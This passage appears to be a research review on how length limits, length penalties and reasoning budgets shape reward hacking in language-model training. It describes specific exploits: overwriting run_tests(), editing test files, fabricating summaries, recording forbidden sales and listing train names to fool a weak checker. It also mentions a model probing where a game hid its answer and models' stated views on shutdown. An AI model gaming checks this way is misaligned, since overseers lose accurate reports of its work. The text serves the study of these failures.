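The shortening also carried over to other subjects. The first model had trained only on mathematics, but its average response fell from 10,072 tokens to 4,639 on graduate-level science questions and from 2,816 to 1,243 on a broad test of general knowledge. This makes it more plausible that an exploit could shrink before it has earned any reward.

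An exploit might not shrink like an honest solution, though. Phrases such as "wait" and "hold on" became much rarer after training, and the model spent a smaller share of its steps exploring alternatives and rechecking its work, and a larger share calculating. If a model usually finds an exploit while doubting its first approach or trying another, training that shortens the exploit could also make it less frequent. In the earlier formula, F(T) would rise while q fell, so their product could rise or fall. *ThinkPrune* measured accuracy and length but not exploits, so it can't show which effect is larger.

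The accuracy of QwQ-32B dropped sharply once its responses became shorter than a certain length. None of the models lost the ability to write long responses. Even after the final stage, the first model averaged 5,631 tokens on problems from the AIME 2024 competition, almost three times that stage's limit.

### Which view the results support

The nonsense text and the Wordle games give some support to the view that short limits suppress exploits. In both cases, stopping generation earlier would have removed a successful exploit or the chance to find one. Neither experiment trained a model under a lower limit, so they support the view only for exploits in the form observed. The run_tests() results are evidence against extending the view to short exploits.

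The evidence that short limits favour short exploits is indirect but better controlled. When the model, the limit and the flaw were held constant, hacking was more common and started earlier on harder problems, across ten runs per setting. This evidence does not show that cutting off honest solutions has the same effect as making them harder to find.

The "absolutely" experiment best fits the view that the model's existing habits matter more than the length limit. Two versions of one model, trained with the same maximum length, took very different times to learn an exploit that was equally short for both. The strongest form of this view, that models barely learn to hack unless told to, doesn't fit the ten coding runs, because models hacked in all ten without a hint.

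*ThinkPrune* weakens the case for relying on a short limit throughout a long run, because a limit that excludes an exploit at step 1 may leave room for it a few hundred steps later. It doesn't directly support any of the three views.

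## Separate the limit from rewards that depend on length

A length limit determines which rollouts can finish, but in many training runs the reward also depends on length. This dependence may be deliberate, as with a length penalty that saves computation, or it may come from a flaw in the scoring, such as a judge that prefers longer answers. Either can change the exploit rate even if no rollout reaches the limit. A developer who changes the limit and sees different exploits therefore needs to check whether the limit was the cause.

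### When longer answers earn more

Reward models trained on people's preferences were an early example of rewards that depend on length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models against such reward models on three kinds of task. On general questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. The researchers sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the overall gain in reward remained within bands, so nearly all of it had come from longer answers. That share was 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions.

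The length limit may partly explain the higher figure for technical questions. Those answers were already close to the limit before training, so the model could earn little more reward by lengthening them. Singhal and colleagues also suggest that technical answers may depend more on features other than length. If the limit did matter, it restricted how far the model could exploit the reward model's preference for length but did not remove that preference.

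Longer answers can also be better. The researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On general questions, language-model judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. Length alone doesn't explain this result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer text but a win rate of only 48%. Training with the length reward seems to have added some useful detail, perhaps because another term in the training objective kept the model from padding its answers with repetition. When the researchers removed that term, answers grew even longer and the win rate fell to 53%.

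Answers also grew longer in more recent training runs. In the biography task, the added claims were mostly unsupported, so the growth was clearly an exploit. The longer answers from Bhaskar and colleagues' chat models are harder to judge, because some of the extra text may have helped the reader.

Singhal and colleagues also compared several ways of controlling length. On general questions, keeping the model closer to its starting point, rescaling the rewards, and replacing overlong answers with others from the batch each cut the average from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, still above the original 100. Each also lowered the reward model's scores. Replacing overlong answers stopped the reward from improving at all in the other two settings, and an explicit length penalty did the same in two of the three.

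For general questions, the researchers balanced the reward model's training data so that people preferred the longer answer no more often than the shorter one. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's preferences also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, where chance is 50%. The original model had apparently learned little besides length on that dataset.

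### When reasoning collapses

Output can also shrink during training without any length penalty. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a team at Meta used GRPO to train models to decide whether content broke a policy. When the reward depended on the final label, the reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and sometimes the models wrote almost nothing before "True" or "False".

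The researchers call this reward hacking. By the definition used here, whether it counts depends on what the developer wanted. If the task is only to give the right label, a model that gives it in fewer words has become more efficient. If moderators also need a sound explanation, the reward is flawed, because an empty explanation gets the same reward as a careful one. The model may also have stopped doing reasoning that would have helped it with difficult cases. With only two labels, even a guess can often earn the reward, which weakens the incentive to reason.

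One way to distinguish these possibilities is to restore the reasoning and see whether the labels improve. The researchers added a reward for staying within a target length range, then another for reasoning that met written criteria. The table shows F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of violations the model catches with the share of its accusations that are correct.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
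|---|---|---|
| Correct label and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| The same, plus target length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| The same, plus target length and reasoning quality | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Longer reasoning made no difference for one model and may have helped the other. Rewarding the quality of the reasoning helped both, which suggests that the models could learn more than they had with short reasoning. However, the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. The quality criteria also gave the models extra information about the policy, so the gain can't be attributed to undoing the collapse alone.

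A target length also stops providing a signal once every rollout meets it, because a bonus that all rollouts receive doesn't change their advantages.

Shorter responses can make other measurements misleading. Liu and colleagues saw the rate of factual errors fall as responses got shorter, but they attribute this to the model making fewer statements. If 5% of statements are wrong, a response with ten statements has about a 40% chance of containing an error, while one with two has about a 10% chance. The model looks more accurate even though each statement is as likely to be wrong as before.

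In a second case, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*) trained 8-billion-parameter models to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. Their first attempts with reinforcement learning alone consistently produced reward hacking and incomplete reasoning, so they fine-tuned the model on example reasoning before reinforcement learning.

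Yet their most accurate model was fine-tuned to output only the label, with no reasoning. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 71.35% for the version that explained its predictions. The two versions had different training data and methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. But it shows that a very short output can be a good solution to this task, so brevity by itself is weak evidence of an exploit.

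### How a trait spreads without being rewarded

Length can also affect exploits indirectly. If exploits tend to be short, anything that favours short rollouts will also favour exploits, even if the reward has no term for the exploit. The Price equation, which George Price developed in 1970 to describe natural selection, expresses this relationship mathematically. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a version for reinforcement learning.

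We can give any property of a rollout a score s. For an exploit, s is 1 if the rollout contains it and 0 otherwise, so the average of s is the exploit rate. For each rollout, w is its probability after an update divided by its probability before. A rollout with w = 1.2 has become 20% more likely. Probabilities still add up to 1 after the update, so the average of w over the old model's rollouts is 1.

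The new exploit rate is the average of w × s over the old model's rollouts, because each old rollout now counts w times as much. Therefore:

change in exploit rate = average(w × s) − average(s)

= average(w × s) − average(w) × average(s)

= covariance of w and s

The second line only multiplies by an average that equals 1. The last line is the definition of covariance, which is positive when rollouts with a high s also tend to have a high w. An exploit becomes more common if training makes the rollouts containing it more likely on average, whatever the reason.

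For a yes-or-no property with rate p, the equation becomes

change = p × (1 − p) × (average w with the exploit − average w without it)

If no rollout contains the exploit, p is zero and nothing changes. This is the discovery condition again.

The full Price equation has a second term that accounts for changes in the same text's score between updates. The score can change when s measures something inside the model, such as the strength of an internal signal. For exploits, the term is zero if the developer uses the same classifier throughout.

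### Why a length penalty can favour exploits

Suppose a model can solve an easy puzzle every time. In a group of ten rollouts, nine are honest solutions of 1,000 tokens and one replaces run_tests() after 200 tokens. All ten pass, so without a length penalty they get the same reward and training doesn't favor the exploit.

Now the developer subtracts 0.1 points per 1,000 tokens. The exploit earns 0.98 and each honest solution earns 0.90, so the group mean is 0.908. For simplicity, assume that w is 1 plus the advantage, without dividing by the standard deviation, and that the group has the same mix of exploits and honest solutions as the model's rollouts overall.

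| Reward | Exploit length | Exploit's reward | Exploit's advantage | Exploit rate after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | any | 1.00 | 0 | 10% |
| Length penalty | 200 tokens | 0.98 | +0.072 | 10.7% |
| Length penalty | 3,000 tokens | 0.70 | −0.18 | 8.2% |

If the same update repeated, the short exploit would make up half of all rollouts after about 28 updates. It would spread only because it is shorter, since the grader gives it no extra reward and the penalty depends only on length. An exploit that needs 3,000 tokens, such as inventing a whole test suite, would become rarer, so a length penalty can also shift a model from one exploit to another.

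Dividing by the standard deviation, which is only 0.024 in this group, raises the short exploit's advantage from 0.072 to 3. A penalty a tenth as large would still give the exploit an advantage of 3, because the differences in reward and the standard deviation shrink together. In a real group, honest solutions also differ in length, which would spread the advantages more evenly. Even so, a penalty that looks negligible beside a reward of 1 can dominate training on puzzles that the model already solves.

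The covariance also splits into separate pressures. If the reward is the pass score minus a penalty k for each token, and w is again 1 plus the advantage, then:

change in exploit rate = covariance(pass, exploit) − k × covariance(length, exploit)

In the easy puzzle, the first term is zero and the second adds 0.72 percentage points. If a harder puzzle had 10% exploits, 50% honest solutions and 40% failures, with the same lengths as before and failures also taking 1,000 tokens, the first term would be 4 percentage points, because exploits pass more often than the other rollouts. The second would still add 0.72. The length penalty therefore causes all of the growth on the easy puzzle but only about 15% on the harder one.

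A hard limit affects the first term by changing which rollouts pass, while a length penalty affects the second. Developers can estimate both terms from an ordinary training log if it records the pass score and the length penalty separately for each rollout. They should calculate the covariances within each prompt's group, as GRPO does with advantages. Some penalties, such as the one *DAPO* applies just below its maximum length, shift with the limit, so changing the limit changes both terms.

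The same reasoning applies to agents that lose reward for making tool calls. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, minus 0.02 for each call. An honest solution that takes 15 calls earns 0.70, while an exploit that edits the test file in four calls earns 0.92. If the penalty applies only to calls beyond a budget of ten, the honest solution earns 0.90 and the exploit earns 1. With a budget of 20, both earn 1. Raising the budget therefore removes an incentive to cheat, even if the budget never stopped an agent from making more calls.

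Penalizing calls in failed attempts as well creates another shortcut. An agent that makes 15 calls and succeeds 20% of the time averages 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so it would do better to give up immediately and get 0. If the penalty applies only to successful attempts, the agent averages 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so trying is better than giving up. This preserves the incentive to attempt difficult tasks honestly, but a short exploit still has an advantage because the grader counts it as a success too.

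### Tests of the equation

Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a toy model that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts, which was small enough to calculate everything exactly. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. They also gave some actions an irrelevant trait, which was either more common or less common among the good actions. GRPO made the trait more common when it was associated with good actions and rarer when it was associated with poor ones. The equation closely reproduced these changes.

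They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Most versions of the prompt included another person's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. To measure how much the model relied on suggestions, the researchers gave it the same questions with different wrong suggestions and recorded whether its answers followed them.

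When suggestions were right at most 25% of the time in training, the model ended up almost unaffected by them. When they were right 50% of the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in one run out of three. At 75% and at 90%, this happened in two runs out of three. Averaged over runs, the total change the equation predicted was within 0.016 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means the suggestion always determines the answer.

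The researchers call such a trait a hitchhiker and distinguish it from reward hacking, because the reward doesn't explicitly target it. The distinction is less clear in this experiment, because the example question has four options and a suggestion that is right half the time beats a random guess. Following the suggestion therefore earns more reward directly until the model learns the arithmetic. A short exploit under a length penalty can be a clearer example of a hitchhiker, as on the easy puzzle, where it passes no more often than the honest solutions.

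The last test tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 steps of training on school mathematics. Features that initially accompanied correct answers generally strengthened, while those that accompanied wrong answers weakened. The predicted and measured changes from one step to the next had a correlation of 0.98.

The equation is an identity, so it must hold if w and s are measured correctly. These close matches therefore mainly show that a manageable number of samples gives good estimates. The equation also can't forecast a run, as the researchers acknowledge, because calculating w requires the model from after the update, and the covariance may be different at the next step.

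None of the three tests measured length or exploits in code, but the method is easy to apply to both. A developer can save two successive checkpoints, sample rollouts from the first, and divide each rollout's probability under the second checkpoint by its probability under the first. The developer can then compare these ratios for rollouts with and without the exploit. A rare exploit requires many samples. Soubki and colleagues scored 1,024 responses for each version of the suggestion at every update. At the 0.09% base rate of the run_tests() exploit, a sample of that size would contain about one exploit, far too few for a useful estimate.

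Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, addresses the same question in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). With researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, it developed Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a misaligned trait more common, so that developers can act on the cause.

### What a length penalty changed in Qwen3-4B

An experiment on Qwen3-4B shows how far the effects of a length penalty can spread. The researchers trained it with a variant of GRPO on about 2,400 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem and this reward:

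reward = accuracy × (1 − α × S(z))

z = (length − mean length) ÷ standard deviation of length

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation cover only the correct rollouts in the group. S is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. When α is 0.4, a correct answer of average length earns 0.8, a much shorter one earns close to 1, and a much longer one earns close to 0.6. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so the model can't gain reward by giving up quickly.

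The formula depends on relative length. In a group with nine honest 1,000-token solutions and one 200-token exploit, the exploit would earn about 0.98 and each honest solution about 0.77. The rewards would be the same if the exploit took 900 tokens, because z would not change. The researchers did not divide advantages by their standard deviation, so α still controlled the strength of the penalty.

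The strongest penalty cut output to about 15% of its original length. The model's math performance held up in the runs that the researchers checked on the AIME 2025 competition. The experiment shows which habits accompanied shorter output, but it can't show whether the penalty increases reward hacking because the model had no flawed grader to exploit.

One was a preference for quicker methods. The researchers gave the model a text of 2,500 tokens containing one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the errors. The original model worked through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with α at 0.4, accuracy fell to 84%. In half of the wrong answers, the model had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found no errors. With 100 attempts per model, the difference is about 2.3 standard errors, which is unlikely but possible by chance. The model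 returned to the original method when asked to work step by step, so it had kept the ability.

The model chose between the two methods at the start of its reasoning, so training had affected its choice of method as well as trimming its wording. If a model chooses between an honest solution and an exploit in the same way, a length penalty could influence that choice too.

A more selective shortcut appeared in a coding task that required the model to turn one method of a class into a separate function and return the complete revised code. The most heavily shortened model usually wrote the new function correctly, but often stopped copying the class at the old method and left out everything after it. On the two tasks where this lowered performance most, the missing methods needed no changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method needed editing, performance recovered completely.

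The benchmark counted the incomplete code as a failure and the model received no reward for it, so this isn't a reward exploit. But the same output could become one in a training run whose tests called only the new function, because it would pass and be shorter than the full answer.

Other changes also fit the covariance argument. Among correct mathematics answers to the same problem, the longest used "wait" more often per token, on average, than the shortest. The penalty favoured the short answers, and the model's rate of "wait" fell during training. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, the model gave more terse refusals and fewer explained ones after training, though the training data contained only mathematics. A comparison of 100 ordinary chat answers found no clear change in tone, confusion, made-up claims or the amount of information given.

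### Whether shorter reasoning hides more

Developers often look for exploits by reading a model's reasoning, and a length penalty could remove that evidence. The researchers tested this with 5,000 multiple-choice questions, each asked once without a hint and once with a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. Among the cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, they counted the reasoning as faithful if it used the hint as a reason for the choice.

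Faithfulness increased with the strength of the length penalty in both Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Across checkpoints, faithfulness rose roughly in line with how much the model had shortened its reasoning on a separate set of mathematics problems. The trained model was also more likely to admit afterwards that it had used the hint, even when it was given the original model's reasoning instead of its own.

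An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, reported the opposite for the same kind of length penalty. It measured faithfulness by searching the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". The Qwen3-4B researchers object that this counts a model as faithful even if it mentions the professor, says it will think independently and then gives the professor's answer. Their language-model judge counted a model as faithful only if its reasoning depended on the hint.

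To check that this explained the disagreement, they tested both measures on the earlier paper's models. When they counted mentions, they reproduced its results within the margin of error for all but one checkpoint, though only after trying several positions for the hint in the prompt. When they counted dependence, they found that faithfulness rose with the penalty. The disagreement is therefore largely about what to count. Dependence is probably the more useful measure for finding exploits, because a passing mention of the grader doesn't reveal that the model is exploiting it.

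The same training that made the model more open about hints also led it to leave methods out in the coding task, and a judge that read its reasoning found no sign that it was going to do so. All the models were small, and the researchers couldn't shorten the reasoning further without damaging performance, so more extreme compression might reverse the gain in openness.

### Check whether length alone explains a change

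Shorter answers might simply be more faithful, in which case the penalty would only have made the model write more of the answers that were already faithful. The researchers tested this by reweighting the original model's results:

1. Sort the original model's hinted answers into bands by length, and calculate the faithfulness rate in each band.
2. Find what share of the trained model's answers falls into each band.
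3. Multiply the original rate by the new share for each band, and add up the results.

The total is the rate we would expect if training had changed only the lengths. With the strongest penalty, the change in length could account for about 41% of the increase in faithfulness, though the test doesn't prove that length caused it. The researchers found no convincing explanation for the other 59%.

The same method works for exploits. Suppose that before training, 10% of rollouts are under 500 tokens. Exploits appear in 4% of these and 0.5% of longer ones, so the overall exploit rate is 0.85%. After training with a length penalty, 60% of rollouts are under 500 tokens and the overall exploit rate is 6%.

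| Length | Exploit rate before | Share of rollouts before | Share of rollouts after | Expected exploits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 4% | 10% | 60% | 2.4% |
| 500 tokens or more | 0.5% | 90% | 40% | 0.2% |
| All rollouts | 0.85% | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |

The shift towards short rollouts alone would produce an exploit rate of 2.6%, so it accounts for 1.75 points of the 5.15 percentage point increase. The other two thirds come from exploits becoming more common among rollouts of the same length. This may be because the grader rewarded exploits directly, which it would have done without the length penalty too. A matching run with α set to zero would measure how much of the increase occurs without the penalty.

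## Separate what training taught from what the test budget reveals

Comparing models from two training runs can be misleading if the developer tests them with different token budgets, even when both runs used the same reward. A model may exploit a grader more often when it has more tokens to reason with, but that doesn't show that longer training rollouts taught it to. The model's weights stay fixed during an evaluation, so a larger test budget can change only which exploits it uses, not which ones it learned. To choose a training limit, a developer needs to know whether models trained under different limits behave differently at the same test budget.

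Separating what a model learned in training from what the test budget reveals takes at least four measurements. For example, a developer could train one copy of a model with a 4,000-token limit and another with a 16,000-token limit, then test each copy under both limits.

| Training limit | Tested with 4,000 tokens | Tested with 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | Short exploits that the model learned or already knew | Exploits that appear only with more reasoning than any training rollout allowed |
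| 16,000 tokens | Exploits from longer training that fit into 4,000 tokens, perhaps because they have become shorter | Exploits that the model uses under the conditions it trained in |

Each row shows the effect of the test budget on one model, and each column shows the effect of the training limit. A developer who tests each model only under its own training limit fills in only the top-left and bottom-right cells, and the difference between those cells mixes the two effects. The invented exploit rates below illustrate this problem.

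| Trained at | Tested at | Case A: reasoning brings out the exploit | Case B: long training teaches a short exploit | Case C: long training teaches a long exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 4,000 | 16,000 | 18% | 3% | 3% |
| 16,000 | 4,000 | 3% | 18% | 3% |
| 16,000 | 16,000 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In all three cases, the rate rises from 2% to 20% when the developer raises both limits together. In case A, a lower training limit would hardly help, because the model would still use the exploit 18% of the time with a test budget of 16,000 tokens. In case B, a lower training limit would prevent most of the exploitation, while a lower test budget would prevent little. In case C, either change would work.

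No published study appears to fill in all four cells, and most of the evidence comes from varying the test budget of finished models.

### Check that the budget changed anything

A model may use far fewer tokens than its budget allows. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 thinking budgets of 32,000 and 4,000 tokens per request. The model used a median of 420 tokens per turn with the larger budget and 387 with the smaller one, so the researchers treat the two settings as repeated samples of one model. Equal exploit rates in such a comparison would not show whether reasoning length matters. An evaluation should report both the token budget and the number of tokens the model used.

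Many models have an effort setting instead of a token budget, and *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) lists several ways developers build one. Qwen3's system interrupts the reasoning when the budget runs out. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in the prompt. Kimi K3's developers penalised rollouts that exceeded a token budget for each problem. DeepSeek distilled V4 from specialist models that it had trained with different length penalties and context windows.

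Interrupting the reasoning changes only the test budget. Changing V4's effort level may also bring out behaviour that a different specialist learned under a different length penalty, so a difference in exploit rates between effort levels could come partly from training.

### More effort usually means more exploits

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) contains the broadest test of reasoning effort. It uses eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers didn't intend. In one, the model has to summarise three articles, but one of the files is empty. The grading script checks only the length and format of each summary, so the model can pass by making up a summary for the missing article. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota by recording sales that break company rules. Two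 settings use coding problems in which one test expects a wrong output, and another uses multiple-choice questions where the prompt includes the wrong answer that will score well.

The researchers compared low and high effort in six models. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000. For the other three, from OpenAI and Google, the researchers used the models' built-in effort settings.

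All six models exploited more at high effort than at low effort on average across the eight settings, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. If effort made no difference and the models' results were independent, all six would show an increase only one time in 64. An overall increase is therefore likely, but the researchers describe it as weak, and every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced exploitation. For example, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales with more effort, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more.

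The two Claude models also exploited at their highest or joint-highest rate with reasoning switched off. Their rate fell with a little reasoning and rose again with more. An evaluator who compared no reasoning with 2,480 tokens would conclude that reasoning reduces exploitation, and one who compared 2,480 with 16,000 would conclude the opposite.

Part of the increase may come from greater ability. In the coding settings, a run counts as an exploit only if the submitted program passes every test, including the wrong one, so the model usually has to solve the rest of the problem too. Suppose a model tries to cheat in 30% of runs at both low and high effort, but succeeds in 40% of those attempts at low effort and 80% at high effort. The measured exploit rate then doubles from 12% to 24%, even though the model tries to cheat just as often. Counting attempts as well as successes would reveal this.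 The multiple-choice exploit needs hardly any ability, because the prompt names the answer.

### When shortcuts replace failures

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in models tested on logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the trains and their cars and states which trains go east. The model has to write a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A weak checker tests only whether the rule gives the right direction for the listed trains, so a model can pass by naming the eastbound ones.

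To catch this, the researchers rename every train and car and check the same answer again, because a real rule still works after the renaming and a list of names doesn't. They call an answer a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the second.

They gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the same 1,000 puzzles at three levels of effort. The table shows averages calculated from their totals, with a final column added.

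| Effort | Tokens per puzzle | Puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Shortcuts as a share of the remaining puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,200 | 55% | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | 4,900 | 68% | 32 | 10% |
| High | 13,100 | 80% | 84 | 41% |

(The paper's breakdown by difficulty adds up to 83 shortcuts at high effort, but its text reports 84.) With more effort, the model failed less often and produced more real solutions and more shortcuts. It was also more likely to cheat when it couldn't solve the task.

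Naming ten trains takes perhaps 100 tokens, so the shortcut fit easily even at low effort. One explanation is that the model falls back on the list only after a long, unsuccessful search for a rule. Helff and colleagues suggest this for larger models, though they think smaller ones are more likely to lose track of the task. If this explanation is right, most of the tokens in a response that uses the shortcut go to the failed search. A training limit that cuts off the search would at first prevent the shortcut too, but the model could later learn to skip the search, because the list earns the reward without it.

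Token use doesn't explain the differences between models. GPT-5-nano produced 368 shortcuts while using about 6,200 tokens per puzzle, less than half what GPT-5-mini used at high effort. The full GPT-5 used about 9,400 tokens and produced four shortcuts, while the open model Olmo 3 32B used about 16,000 and produced none.

### What the training comparisons add

Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps, one with the weak checker and the other with the check with renamed trains. Under the weak checker, the model's scores from that checker and on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, the weak-checker score kept climbing while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero.

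This is strong evidence that the flaw in the checker caused the model to learn shortcuts, but it doesn't show how the length limit affected that learning. The paper lists no limit for these runs and says they followed the default Olmo 3 setup. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a maximum response length of 32,000 tokens for its reasoning models, so that was probably the limit in both runs. Because the runs differed only in the checker, the limit can't explain the gap. A lower limit might have prevented the shortcuts, or it might have cut off so many real solutions that the model learned shortcuts sooner.

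The paper separates training from test-time reasoning more directly by comparing Olmo 3 32B with Olmo 3.1 32B, which had the same training setup but more reinforcement learning. Olmo 3.1 produced 13 shortcuts on the 1,000 puzzles, while Olmo 3 produced none. Olmo 3.1 also used slightly fewer tokens per puzzle, about 14,600, so more reasoning at test time can't explain the new shortcuts. The extra training probably does, though this is only one pair of models.

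Other before-and-after comparisons are harder to interpret. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Exploit rates were 32% to 170% higher after training, in relative terms. The average increase was about 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. But in three of the four comparisons, only the later model reasoned before answering, so training and the amount of reasoning at test time changed together. This resembles the comparison between the top-left and bottom-right cells.

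Both models in the remaining pair, two versions of Olmo 3, reasoned before answering. That pair had the smallest increase, as we would expect if part of the increase in the other pairs came from reasoning at test time. The researchers instead suggest that the earlier Olmo model may already have picked up some habits from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models whose answers it had trained on. They also can't tell how much of the exploitation comes from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning.

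### Harder tasks lead to longer reasoning and more exploits

Evaluators sometimes sort a model's responses by length and find more exploits among the long ones. Task difficulty alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a model exploits 1% of easy tasks and 10% of hard tasks, regardless of response length. It writes short responses to 90% of easy tasks and long responses to 90% of hard ones. With 1,000 tasks of each type, 1.9% of short responses and 9.1% of long responses contain an exploit.

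The train puzzles have this problem. Across all the models, 458 shortcuts were in the harder half of the puzzles and only 40 in the easier half, and harder puzzles also tend to need more tokens. GPT-5-nano produced about three quarters of the shortcuts, so the pooled figures mostly describe one model. Comparing effort levels in GPT-5-mini is more informative because the puzzles were the same at each level.

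Comparing several responses to the same task removes differences in difficulty between tasks, but the model still chooses how long to reason. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, a study of tasks on which models do worse with more reasoning. They used two methods:

- In the controlled version, they asked the model to use a particular reasoning budget.
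- In the natural version, they sampled five responses to each question without mentioning a budget, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy at each rank.

When five irrelevant pieces of mathematics were added to a simple counting question, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest responses to 30% for its longest, but the controlled version showed no such drop. Long responses may result from the model's mistakes rather than cause them. The same could apply to exploits, since a model that gets stuck on a task may both write more and look for another way to pass.

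The controlled version is also imperfect, because telling a model to think harder may change more than the length of its reasoning. But it comes closer to showing what happens when the budget changes, which is what a developer choosing a budget needs to know.

### Finding an exploit or thinking better of it

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest two ways reasoning might affect exploitation. If a model exploits on impulse but generally reasons towards acceptable behaviour, more reasoning gives it a chance to reconsider. More reasoning could also help a model that exploits deliberately work out how to do it.

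The shortcuts in the train puzzles fit the deliberate explanation, because GPT-5-mini used none at low effort. The high rate in the Claude models without reasoning fits the impulsive one. Both could be true of the same model if it needs only a little reasoning to reject an obvious exploit but much more to find a hidden one. The researchers also suggest that the Claude models may behave in a qualitatively different way with no reasoning than with a little.

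*Hack-Verifiable Environments* gives an example of both processes in one model. While playing Wordle, Gemini 3.1 Pro found that the game filled in missing letters of a short guess from the secret word. It declined to use this bug because that would break the rules, and returned to ordinary guessing. It also kept investigating where the game stored the secret word.

The work on inverse scaling suggests one way longer reasoning could lead to exploits. In one task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. In the counting tasks, models often tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, relevant or not. A model that reasons for longer could likewise use a leaked answer or a passing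 mention of run_tests() that it might ignore in a short response. But using the extra details in these tasks made the models less accurate and brought no reward, so the experiments don't show that models use extra reasoning to look for reward.

The effect also varies between models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* reports a test that asked models how they would feel about being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of answers accepting it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and hardly changed for DeepSeek-R1. Trends on the other safety questions were mostly flat or noisy. These results measure stated preferences, not exploits, but they suggest that the effect of a larger budget on one model may not hold for others.

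A developer can investigate the two explanations by forcing early answers, as TRACE does. If the early answers use the exploit but the final answer doesn't, the model has probably reconsidered. If the exploit appears only in later answers, the model probably needed some reasoning to find it or resort to it.

Clear evidence that a model reconsiders exploits wouldn't show that a long training limit is safe. During a test, the model isn't penalized for rejecting an exploit. In training with a flawed grader, a rollout that rejects a working exploit and then fails honestly gets less reward than one that uses it. GRPO would therefore make reconsidering rarer on tasks the model can't solve honestly, and the extra reasoning that protected against the exploit at the start of training might no longer do so by the end.

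### Tasks with more steps

For agents, the test budget often depends on the number of steps in the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested chains of up to seven steps, in which each step needs files from earlier ones. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately as chains grew to four steps, jumped at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

Thaman attributes the jump to the content of the fifth step. In all four task families, the agent can check its own work in the first four steps, but the grader judges the fifth on data or limits hidden from the agent. A five-step chain therefore adds a new kind of task as well as more work, so the jump doesn't show that exploitation rises sharply at a certain length.

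Longer chains also give an agent more opportunities to cheat. If it has a 2% chance of cheating at each step, it will cheat at least once in 4% of two-step chains, 8% of four-step chains and 13% of seven-step chains. This could explain a gradual rise in the exploit rate but not a jump. In chains of small, simple tasks, the average exploit rate at five steps was 2.3%, compared with 8.1% in the main benchmark, so the number of steps isn't the only factor.

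The curves for individual models are imprecise because each model attempted only five chains of each length, so a single extra exploit raises its rate by 20 percentage points. Time pressure may also affect the exploit rates, since agents had 15 minutes per task. If a whole chain counted as one task, they had more than seven minutes per step in a two-step chain but only about two minutes per step in a seven-step chain.

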